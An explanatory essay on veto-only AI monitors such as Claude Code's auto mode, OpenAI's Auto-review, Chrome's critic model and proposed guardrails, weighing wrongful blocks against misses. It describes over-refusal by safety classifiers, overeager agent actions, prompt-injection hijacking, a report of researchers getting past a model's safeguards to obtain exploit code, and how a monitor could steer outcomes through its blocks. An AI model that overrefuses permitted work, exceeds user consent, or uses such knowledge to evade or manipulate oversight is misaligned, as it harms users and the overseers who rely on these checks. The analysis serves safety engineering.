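# Veto-only AI monitors and the hazards of blocking power

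## What is a veto-only monitor, and why is it thought to be low-risk?

A veto-only monitor is an AI system that reviews what another AI system is about to do and can only allow or block it. It cannot propose, change or carry out actions itself. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run such monitors over products that act on a user's behalf, and some researchers who worry about much more powerful AI want to build similar checks around it.

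Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor, a second model that checks risky commands from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, before they run. It explains the feature with an incident in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch, in the version-control system git, is a separate line of work on the same code, stored either on the programmer's own machine (a "local" branch) or on a shared server (a "remote" branch). Claude Code listed the remote branches, used a search pattern to select some and issued a command to delete them. But the request was vague, the user may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion was irreversible. The second model would block this command, so the branches would stay on the server. Claude Code would receive the refusal, with a reason, and look for a safer way to do the job. Auto mode is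 now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

In this story, Claude Code is the agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. The second model is the monitor. A monitor can block an action, which stops it from happening, or flag it, which raises an alert and leaves the decision to someone else. A flag-only monitor can only flag actions.

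A monitor can make two kinds of error. A wrongful block, or false positive, stops an action that was harmless or wanted, such as deleting the shared branches when the user really did want them gone. A miss, or false negative, lets a harmful action through. Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more wrongful blocks, or the reverse. The fallback is whatever happens in place of a blocked action. In Claude Code, the agent normally tries another route; elsewhere, the fallback may be a question to the user, an answer from a less capable model, or nothing.

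"Veto-only" describes a model's role in a larger system rather than the model itself. The surrounding software uses the model's verdict only to decide whether a proposed action runs. Anthropic's monitor runs on Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, and Google built its own with Gemini. Either model could work as an agent if it were connected to a command line.

### The argument for low risk

A veto-only monitor can only block actions that the agent proposes, so even a monitor that is corrupt or fails unexpectedly cannot send an email or delete a file unless the agent first tries to. A monitor with permission to rewrite commands would lack this limit, since rewriting a command is effectively issuing a new one.

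Its output is also very small. A bare verdict carries one bit of information, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor outputs only a yes to block or a no to allow. A hundred such verdicts carry at most a hundred bits, roughly as much as a sentence or two of English. A monitor with bad intentions would therefore have little room to pass instructions to the agent or talk a human into something. In practice it has more room, because refusals tend to come with explanations. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable reviewer for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, which gives a rationale with each rejection to help Codex continue safely. The rationale makes a wrongful block less disruptive, but it also means that free text flows from the monitor to the agent.

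Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer with a narrower job makes the approval policy easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. A tester can collect thousands of proposed actions, ask people to mark which ones should run, and count how often the monitor wrongly blocks or wrongly allows an action. An agent with an open-ended task is much harder to grade because it can succeed or fail in so many ways. A narrow job also lets designers keep dangerous input away from the monitor. Anthropic, for example, withholds the agent's own prose from its monitor so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action.

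The last part of the case concerns the monitor's mistakes. If it misses a harmful action, the action goes ahead as it would have without a monitor, so the miss seems to add no damage. If it wrongly blocks a harmless action, the user loses a little time, but everything else seems to stay as it was. On this reasoning, a monitor may prevent harm and has no way to cause any.

The comparison with "no monitor" can mislead, though, because companies install these systems partly so that agents can do more without asking. In that case the monitor replaces a person. Anthropic concedes that its monitor is "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully approving every action by hand. When the monitor misses a harmful action, that user is worse off than under manual approval.

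### Who relies on it

The argument above is a composite. Three prominent designs each rely on part of it, and their designers mostly make weaker claims.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers the fullest theory of why a monitor might be safe. It proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains observations and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals. The system has a world model, which generates theories to account for the data, and an inference machine, which returns the probability of an answer to a given question. One proposed use is as a guardrail that checks the outputs of other AI systems before they affect the world.

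The check would run as follows. An agent proposes an action. The Scientist AI considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, because a word like "harm" admits several. It estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If that probability is above a threshold fixed in advance, the guardrail rejects the action. In symbols, it blocks action *a* when

P(*a* violates some plausible reading of the rule) > τ,

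where τ expresses how much risk people are willing to run. The estimate may itself be off, so the authors want a more conservative threshold where the system is unsure of its own number. Suppose τ is 1 per cent, and the system puts the risk at 0.5 per cent but cannot exclude 3 per cent. A cautious guardrail would block. The fallback might be a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds.

Bengio and colleagues base their case for the safety of this design on more than the veto. They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that the loss-of-control dangers they describe require all three, and the Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very few affordances. Even so, they say that more research is needed to establish whether such a guardrail would guarantee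 absolute safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. They also require the guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, since otherwise the agent might get round it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea of a monitor as small and simple, because even a narrow output would have to draw on broad knowledge.

The argument from the absence of goals does not yet cover the guardrail they would build first. That guardrail is an adapted language model, which they call "not perfectly reliable", and it may have picked up some human-like agency by learning to imitate people. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop the Scientist AI, now makes a stronger claim about the finished system, that accuracy and safety reinforce one another and that the honesty that makes its predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. If true, this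 would be good evidence that the monitor does not lie, but it would not show how much harm an honest monitor could do by blocking actions.

An earlier proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), relies on formal proof. It describes a system with a world model (here a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification. Any output "must be approved by the verifier" before it can affect the world. This is the strongest version of the narrow-and-testable claim, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people need to understand only that code, not the AI that found the proof.

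People often call this verifier a "gatekeeper", a term from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The gatekeeper in that plan is an AI that must understand everything an agent's behaviour could lead to in the real world and keep the agent within agreed limits. Here too, the AI needs very broad knowledge to exercise a narrow power.

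The resulting guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, that bound drops to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. They also point out that stopping can be dangerous, as when the controller of a moving self-driving car is disabled, so a system of this kind needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

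The ARIA programme has since changed its focus. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and set out a programme built around verification tools and societal resilience. Ammann's reasons were the pace of AI progress and the state of international agreement, so the technical case for a gatekeeper is roughly unchanged.

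Google has already built a veto-only monitor into Chrome, whose agent reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. A page may contain text planted to hijack the agent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action after the planning model has chosen it and vetoes any that does not serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. It therefore has less context than the planner, but Parker argues that it also has "a simpler job". After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and it can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing.

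In the post, Parker presents the critic as one layer among several. Other layers limit which sites the agent may use, ask the user to confirm a purchase, or scan pages for planted instructions. Parker doesn't promise complete protection or give error rates for the critic, and claims only that the web cannot poison it *directly*. The web could still poison it indirectly, because the metadata describes an action chosen by a planner that has read the page. Google has elsewhere made a stronger claim, calling the critic a "secure gatekeeper" that instantly vetoes a hijacked action.

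### A veto as an interface, prevention as a goal

All these designs restrict what the monitor can do. A system with the goal of preventing something is different, although "its job is to stop harmful actions" would describe both kinds of system equally well.

Suppose someone gives a capable agent the usual tools and tells it to make sure nobody ever deletes a shared branch. It could revoke the programmers' passwords, copy the code to a server they can't reach, or shut down every other agent on the network. Each of these actions would help prevent deletions, but would also have other consequences. The low-risk argument doesn't apply to this agent, because it relies on the monitor never starting any actions.

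Bengio and colleagues distinguish affordances, the actions a system can take, from goal-directedness. A veto interface limits affordances, while a goal of prevention involves goal-directedness, and a system can have either without the other. A monitor whose only power is a veto could still aim for particular outcomes. It would then have a motive to block a harmless step because of what that step might lead to.

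Under their definition, a classifier trained simply to fit the evidence has no preference, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does. Working monitors often have roughly this sort of bias. Anthropic, for example, instructs the first stage of its monitor to "err on the side of blocking". Such a bias is far from scheming, but the Scientist AI design tries to avoid even this by having the model supply a probability and letting people choose the threshold.

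### What the argument needs

For the low-risk argument to go through, four things have to be true:

1. Stopping an action costs little.
2. Nobody but the monitor's rightful operators controls the veto.
3. The check reaches every action and keeps working.
4. The monitor cannot steer outcomes through its choice of what to block.

The claim that a wrongful block leaves the world as it was holds only if stopping does little harm. Circumstances can change while an action is blocked, as in the self-driving car example, and harm that is trivial for one action may add up over millions.

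Who controls the veto matters because an outsider who can trigger it at will can stop someone else's agent, even though the veto doesn't let them run commands. The outsider may not even need to break into the monitor if they can show it something that looks dangerous.

People rely on a monitor once it is in place, so it matters how many of the agent's actions it checks. Some of the gaps are deliberate. Claude Code lets its agent read files and edit those inside the project without consulting the monitor, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that Codex may act inside its sandbox, the restricted area where it works freely, in ways the reviewer never sees. Computer security has long used the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks every access and that nobody can tamper with, which is a demanding standard. Someone must also decide in advance whether the agent runs unchecked or stops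 if the monitor crashes.

The premise about steering is the least obvious, because a single verdict conveys so little. A series of verdicts can convey much more, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one option from about a million. An agent that is blocked usually tries something else, so repeated blocks might push it towards whatever options remain. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar problem. A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers, and some predictions help to make themselves true. If its training rewarded long-run accuracy, the system could even earn more reward by making the world more predictable. They propose asking for probabilities in a hypothetical world where the system's output has no influence. A monitor's verdict is meant to have an effect, so it is less clear how far this remedy applies to the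 decision to block.

What follows tests these premises, beginning with the cost of stopping, which the companies that run such monitors have started to measure.

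## What do wrongful blocks cost?

The argument that veto-only monitors are low-risk assumes that stopping an action does little harm. Whether that harm counts as small depends on the benefit of the block, so it helps to work out first when the benefit outweighs the harm.

### The blocking threshold

Suppose a monitor estimates that a proposed action is harmful with probability *p*. Let C_b be the cost of a wrongful block and C_m the cost of a miss. Blocking does damage only if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_b. Allowing the action does damage only if it was harmful, at an expected cost of *p* × C_m. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *p* × C_m is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_b, which rearranges to

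*p* > C_b / (C_b + C_m).

The fraction on the right is the blocking threshold. It gives a value for τ, which Bengio and colleagues leave people to choose in their guardrail. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 per cent.

A monitor that applies this rule perfectly will still block many harmless actions. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it should block an action that it rates as 2 per cent likely to cause harm, even though 98 out of 100 such actions would have done none. A wrongful block may therefore reflect somebody's judgement that misses are very harmful, rather than a malfunction, and the dispute is then about whether that judgement was correct.

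Costs differ from one action to the next, so a single threshold for a whole product will be wrong for many of them. The threshold also depends on the fallback. If a good fallback halves C_b in the example above, the threshold drops to about 0.5 per cent and the monitor should block more. But the formula assumes that a correct block averts all of the harm. If the fallback does part of the damage anyway, blocking achieves less and the threshold should rise. The two costs may also fall on different people, in which case the choice between blocking and allowing depends on whose costs count.

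### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic in effect chose a very low threshold for Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use, but it has stricter monitors. These monitors are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests and answers about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). When a classifier fired, Anthropic's apps passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. At launch this happened to most requests about biology and chemistry. Across all users, it happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

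Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company released the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology. Useful and dangerous work can look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can therefore pass off weapons work as ordinary research, and Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give such an attacker abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release for all uses by further weeks or months, so Anthropic released the broad one, though it expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists.

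This is a fairly persuasive argument against delay. A biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 in June was no worse off than in May, and people in other fields gained a better model. But the loss looks larger when compared with what the biologist could have had. Anthropic reported at the launch that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. Delays to drug research also affect future patients, who have no say in how strict a classifier is.

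The 5 per cent figure is an average over all users, including the many who never ask about biology. Outside testers found higher rates because their tests contain more science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, the rate was about 35 per cent, and the switch could happen in the middle of a task.

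Another tester, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 both with and without the fallback, which comes close to measuring C_b directly. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had stopped. When Vals counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56 per cent, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The gap of nearly 38 points is the share of questions that the classifiers stopped and Opus 4.8 then got right. Since the combined system got fewer than 7 per cent of all questions wrong, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least five in six of the stopped questions correctly. A user with the fallback therefore usually still got a correct answer after a wrongful block on this exam. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API had no fallback by default, so a wrongful block left them with no answer.

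Exam questions, however, understate the loss from falling back to Opus 4.8, because it is already good at them. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 per cent for diverted tasks. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the loss, but it suggests that using a weaker substitute reduces performance more on long, difficult work.

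The Vals results also show that an average score can obscure heavy refusals in particular subjects. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the firm's overall index only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, but Vals reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous study, tested the launch version of Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, fifteen from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them. They blocked all fifteen in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and eleven in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

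Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but fifteen blocks out of fifteen would be unlikely if the true block rate were much below 80 per cent. Anthropic had set out to block almost all biology, so the classifier seems to have worked as intended when it blocked questions about giraffes, though the probe describes the result as a misfire. The computer-security questions all got through, which seems to conflict with Vals's finding of near-total refusal in that field, but textbook questions may not have triggered a classifier built to catch hacking.

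### How the blocks changed after launch

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for all users until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards. They had prompted it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, so it considered the failure minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

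Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The threshold formula leaves out one benefit of a wide margin, which is that small failures of the monitor do little damage. Someone who slips slightly past the classifier ends up among harmless requests rather than dangerous ones.

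The episode also suggests that a miss can hurt a company more than it hurts the public. Anthropic considered the miss nearly harmless, but then went almost three weeks without its best public model. A company in that position has a reason to block more than the danger to the public would justify. Commercial pressure can also lead a company to block too little, since irritated customers leave at once and most of the harm from a serious miss would fall on strangers. Either way, the threshold a company picks reflects its own losses, which may differ a good deal from society's.

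In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that define harmless and dangerous requests, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly get through. Those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

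A designer can produce a drop like this either by raising the threshold, which lets through more harmless and more harmful requests, or by improving the estimate of *p*, so that more harmless requests fall below the same threshold. Anthropic attributes the change to better discrimination and checked that the classifier still generally fired on dangerous research. But its announcement doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 per cent drop Anthropic achieved without letting through more harmful requests.

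Fable 5.1 followed in September with 60 per cent fewer wrongful blocks in cybersecurity, according to an Anthropic figure reported by the developer paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* and by ITPro in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, reports that strong safeguards remain in both fields and points to recently expanded programmes through which organisations can apply for the less restricted model. Checking who is asking can also reduce wrongful blocks, because the same request can be much less likely to lead to harm when it comes from a vetted vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account.

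Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, gives an unusually direct measure of how much the blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. paddo points out that these aren't hacking tasks. The 5.1-point gap wouldn't be conclusive by itself, since each score has a standard error of about two points. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards were triggered, and that is better evidence than the scores alone.

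### What a fallback leaves behind

A block can affect more than the answer it stops. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, explains that when a block moves a conversation to the Opus model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another block, because the original request is still in the conversation. In some categories, including biology, users also pay for a request that the classifier stops before any answer appears. Anthropic makes this charge to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says these categories have its lowest rates of wrongful blocks.

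The fallback can also bring risks. paddo describes an evaluation from the Fable 5.1 system card in which simulated attackers tried to hijack the model while it was coding. The safeguards diverted 64 per cent of requests to weaker models. Every successful attack came through an answer from one of those models, and none came through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifiers divert the requests that look most suspicious and are supposed to fire in a simulated attack. Still, a hijacked agent can do damage whichever model runs it, and here the block moved the job to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

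### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Fable 5's classifiers guard against rare and possibly catastrophic misuse. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode makes far more decisions, with less at stake in each, and Anthropic has published its error rates.

The monitor reviews most actions before they run, including shell commands and web requests, but not reading files or editing the project. Many users have given the agent standing permission to run any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode suspends that permission, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the monitor.

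The monitor receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It checks each command against more than twenty rules, which cover things like destroying data, leaking it, weakening security or skipping a review. It then applies a few exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists, and checks whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions of any variant, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

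The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. The same model then reviews the small share of commands that the first stage flags, using the same information but reasoning step by step before it decides. Anthropic measured wrongful blocks and misses on real commands from its employees, and also measured misses on artificial attempts to steal data.

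| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An "overeager" action is one where the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user allowed. The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the wrongful blocks but more than doubles the misses. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often agents try something dangerous, which the table doesn't show. If one checked action in a thousand is dangerous, the same reasoning as for the threshold implies that the second stage is worth having as long as a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. If only one in ten thousand is dangerous, the figure is about 7,800. Missing a command that could delete a company's production database might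 well be worse than 7,800 wrongful blocks, and Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode in place of careful human review for such systems.

The miss rate is also much less certain than the rate of wrongful blocks. The monitor missed about nine of 52 actions (17 per cent), and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. Consent is hard to infer from a few typed messages, and a monitor that required explicit consent every time would wrongly block many more actions.

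### Deny and continue

Even at a rate of 0.4 per cent, a long session is likely to include a wrongful block. If an agent makes 500 harmless calls that the monitor checks, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.996^500), and the expected number is two. With the first stage alone, the expected number would be more than 42. Each further monitor with its own veto would add more wrongful blocks.

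When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. As in the example of the old branches, the agent receives the refusal, the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. If every block ended the session, auto mode would be nearly useless for long jobs. Anthropic reckons that with this design a wrongful block means a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path. Each wrongful block is therefore less disruptive, though the design doesn't reduce how often they happen.

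After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands over to the user. If no user is present, as in an automated overnight job, the process ends. This limit is meant for an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, but wrongful blocks count towards it too. If 0.4 per cent of checked calls are wrongly blocked, an agent would reach twenty wrongful blocks after about 5,000 calls on average. The second stage helps make the limit workable, because at the first stage's rate of 8.5 per cent the agent would reach twenty after only about 235 calls.

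Wrongful blocks aren't independent, so three in a row are much more likely than if they were. An agent whose harmless command is blocked will probably try something similar, and the monitor may block that for the same reason. If the only sensible way to do a job triggers a rule, the monitor could block the agent three times within a minute. Retrying takes little effort only when there is another reasonable way to do the work.

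Under some of the newer rules, the monitor should refuse an action even when the user asks for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls these rules "hard denies" and gives examples such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Other changes give the monitor more information. For instance, before a command that could discard work, the monitor is now told whether there are unsaved changes, which should reduce both misses and wrongful blocks. The article reports fewer misses in adversarial tests, but no new rate of wrongful blocks.

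### What a denial rate measures

OpenAI's Auto-review reviews fewer actions, because Codex needs its approval only to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

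The reviewer denied 7 actions, about 1 per cent of those it reviewed and 0.07 per cent of all actions. The rate of wrongful blocks could be anywhere from zero, if all seven actions were dangerous, to those figures, if all seven were harmless. Codex found another way in four cases, but that doesn't show whether those denials were right, since an agent can often find another way to do something harmless.

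A separate test comes closer. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of actions that users had themselves approved, so it would have blocked the other 0.9 per cent. That is a rough upper estimate of the wrongful-block rate, since users may have approved some dangerous actions that the reviewer was right to block. It isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4 per cent, because the two monitors review different selections of commands.

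The same caution applies to a figure from Gusto, a company that uses auto mode. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions include a denial and takes this as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But wrongful blocks alone could equally produce that figure if every session were harmless, had about 26 checked calls, and each call had a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked.

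The share of denials that are wrong also depends on how rare dangerous calls are. If we assume again that one call in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 10,000 checked calls, auto mode would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. A user would find that roughly five denials in six were mistakes, even though the monitor stops most of the dangerous calls and allows 99.6 per cent of the harmless ones.

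### Over-refusal and defensive security

Before agents were common, researchers were already measuring a related problem called over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks dangerous. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) extended the idea to about 80,000 machine-written prompts. Both test whether a chatbot refuses a single question. A separate monitor that judges an agent's commands partway through a job can make quite different mistakes, so a good score on either benchmark is weak evidence that the monitor will avoid wrongful blocks.

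In more recent work on agents, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*SKILLSHIELD*, 2026) added security instructions to the system prompts of coding agents and tested them on 731 ordinary programming tasks. On average, the agents refused 0.14 per cent of these on safety grounds. This is encouraging, as it suggests that a security policy need not make an agent useless. But these were the agents' own refusals, without any monitor. The researchers also didn't measure whether the agents completed the tasks, so an agent that accepted a task and then avoided every step that looked risky would pass this test.

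Defensive security work is a harder case, because defenders handle the same material as attackers. Someone investigating a break-in has to read malicious code, and someone fixing a flaw has to understand how to exploit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a test in which a language model picked out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of security-related traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 had, but still more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model, which led to more blocks on harmless work.

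The test depends on Anthropic's own classification of security work. Its draft framework for judging attacks on Fable 5's safeguards sorts this work into four groups. Fixing known flaws, analysing logs and responding to incidents count as benign, and the classifiers aren't meant to block them. Scanning public systems counts as low-risk, but the classifiers block a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin. The classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, and outright criminal uses such as ransomware.

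Anthropic's system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". An authorised penetration test falls outside that definition because the classifier is intended to block it, even though the block is wrongful to the people who had permission to run the test. Making the classifier more accurate will not prevent such blocks unless the policy changes. A 60 per cent fall in false positives may therefore help a penetration tester much less than someone patching software.

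### When people switch the checks off

Wrongful blocks do further harm if they lead people to remove the monitor. The best evidence on this comes from prompts that ask a user to approve each command, an older kind of check. Most of these prompts concern harmless actions, so they affect users much like wrongful blocks that a click can undo.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. They reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, but the constant small requests seem to wear them down. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every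 five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habits at OpenAI, whose employees presumably understand the risk better than most people. "A sizable minority" of users there had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one had set Codex to automatically approve a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections disabled.

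The strongest practical argument for auto mode and Auto-review is that few users would otherwise check each command carefully. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers suggests that even people who see the prompts catch little. A monitor that misses 17 per cent of overeager actions is a large improvement on no check at all.

Wrongful blocks can also lead people to switch a monitor off, which is a reason to keep them rare even if the monitor then misses more. With both stages on in every session, auto mode misses 17 per cent of overeager actions. The first stage alone would miss 6.6 per cent but wrongly block about twenty times as many harmless ones. Suppose those extra blocks led people to switch the monitor off in one session out of nine, and that overeager actions are spread evenly over sessions. Every overeager action in the unmonitored sessions would get through, so the overall miss rate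 would be 1/9 + (8/9 × 6.6 per cent), or about 17 per cent again. If people switched it off in more sessions than that, the stricter monitor would let through more overeager actions than the lenient one.

The usage figures for prompts measure how people react to a question that interrupts them, so they may make one in nine look easier to reach than it is. A monitor that returns its denials to the agent is less of a nuisance, and neither company's article reports how many people leave auto mode or Auto-review after a wrongful block.

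Fable 5's users don't have this option. They can turn off the automatic fallback, but according to Anthropic's help page, a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The difference makes sense given who would be harmed if a monitor missed something dangerous. In Claude Code, a miss mostly puts the user's own files and systems at risk, so there is a case for letting the user decide how much friction to accept. A biological weapon would harm other people, whose protection shouldn't depend on the user's patience. A frustrated user can still take the request to another company's model, which may have weaker safeguards or none.

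## Is a monitor that only raises flags safer?

A designer who wants to avoid wrongful blocks altogether could use a flag-only monitor, whose false alarms don't stop work by themselves. In the example of the old branches, the programmer would get a warning that the command deletes shared branches and decide what to do.

The designer still has to choose what happens before someone reads the flag. If the command runs without waiting, the branches may be gone by then. If the command waits for an answer, the flag is a temporary block, and in an overnight job it may last until morning. Either way, much of the risk depends on whether the person or institution that receives the flag ignores it or treats it as proof.

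### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains this with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

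The same arithmetic applies to a monitor. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of harmful actions (its recall) and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones (its false alarm rate). If 100 of a million actions are harmful, the monitor flags 99 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Only 99 / (99 + 9,999) of its alarms, or just under 1 per cent, are therefore correct.

In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of actions that are harmful), *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

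P(harmful | alarm) = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When harmful actions are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the recall. In the example, raising the recall to 100 per cent barely changes the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent raises that share to about 9 per cent.

Axelsson wrote about software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two attempted intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If the rate were one in a thousand, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right.

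Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep responding to a system that raised so many false alarms. Studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though nobody had run similar experiments in computer security. People now call this loss of attention alarm fatigue. Burglars can exploit it, and Axelsson cited old security advice that the best time to attack an alarm system is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

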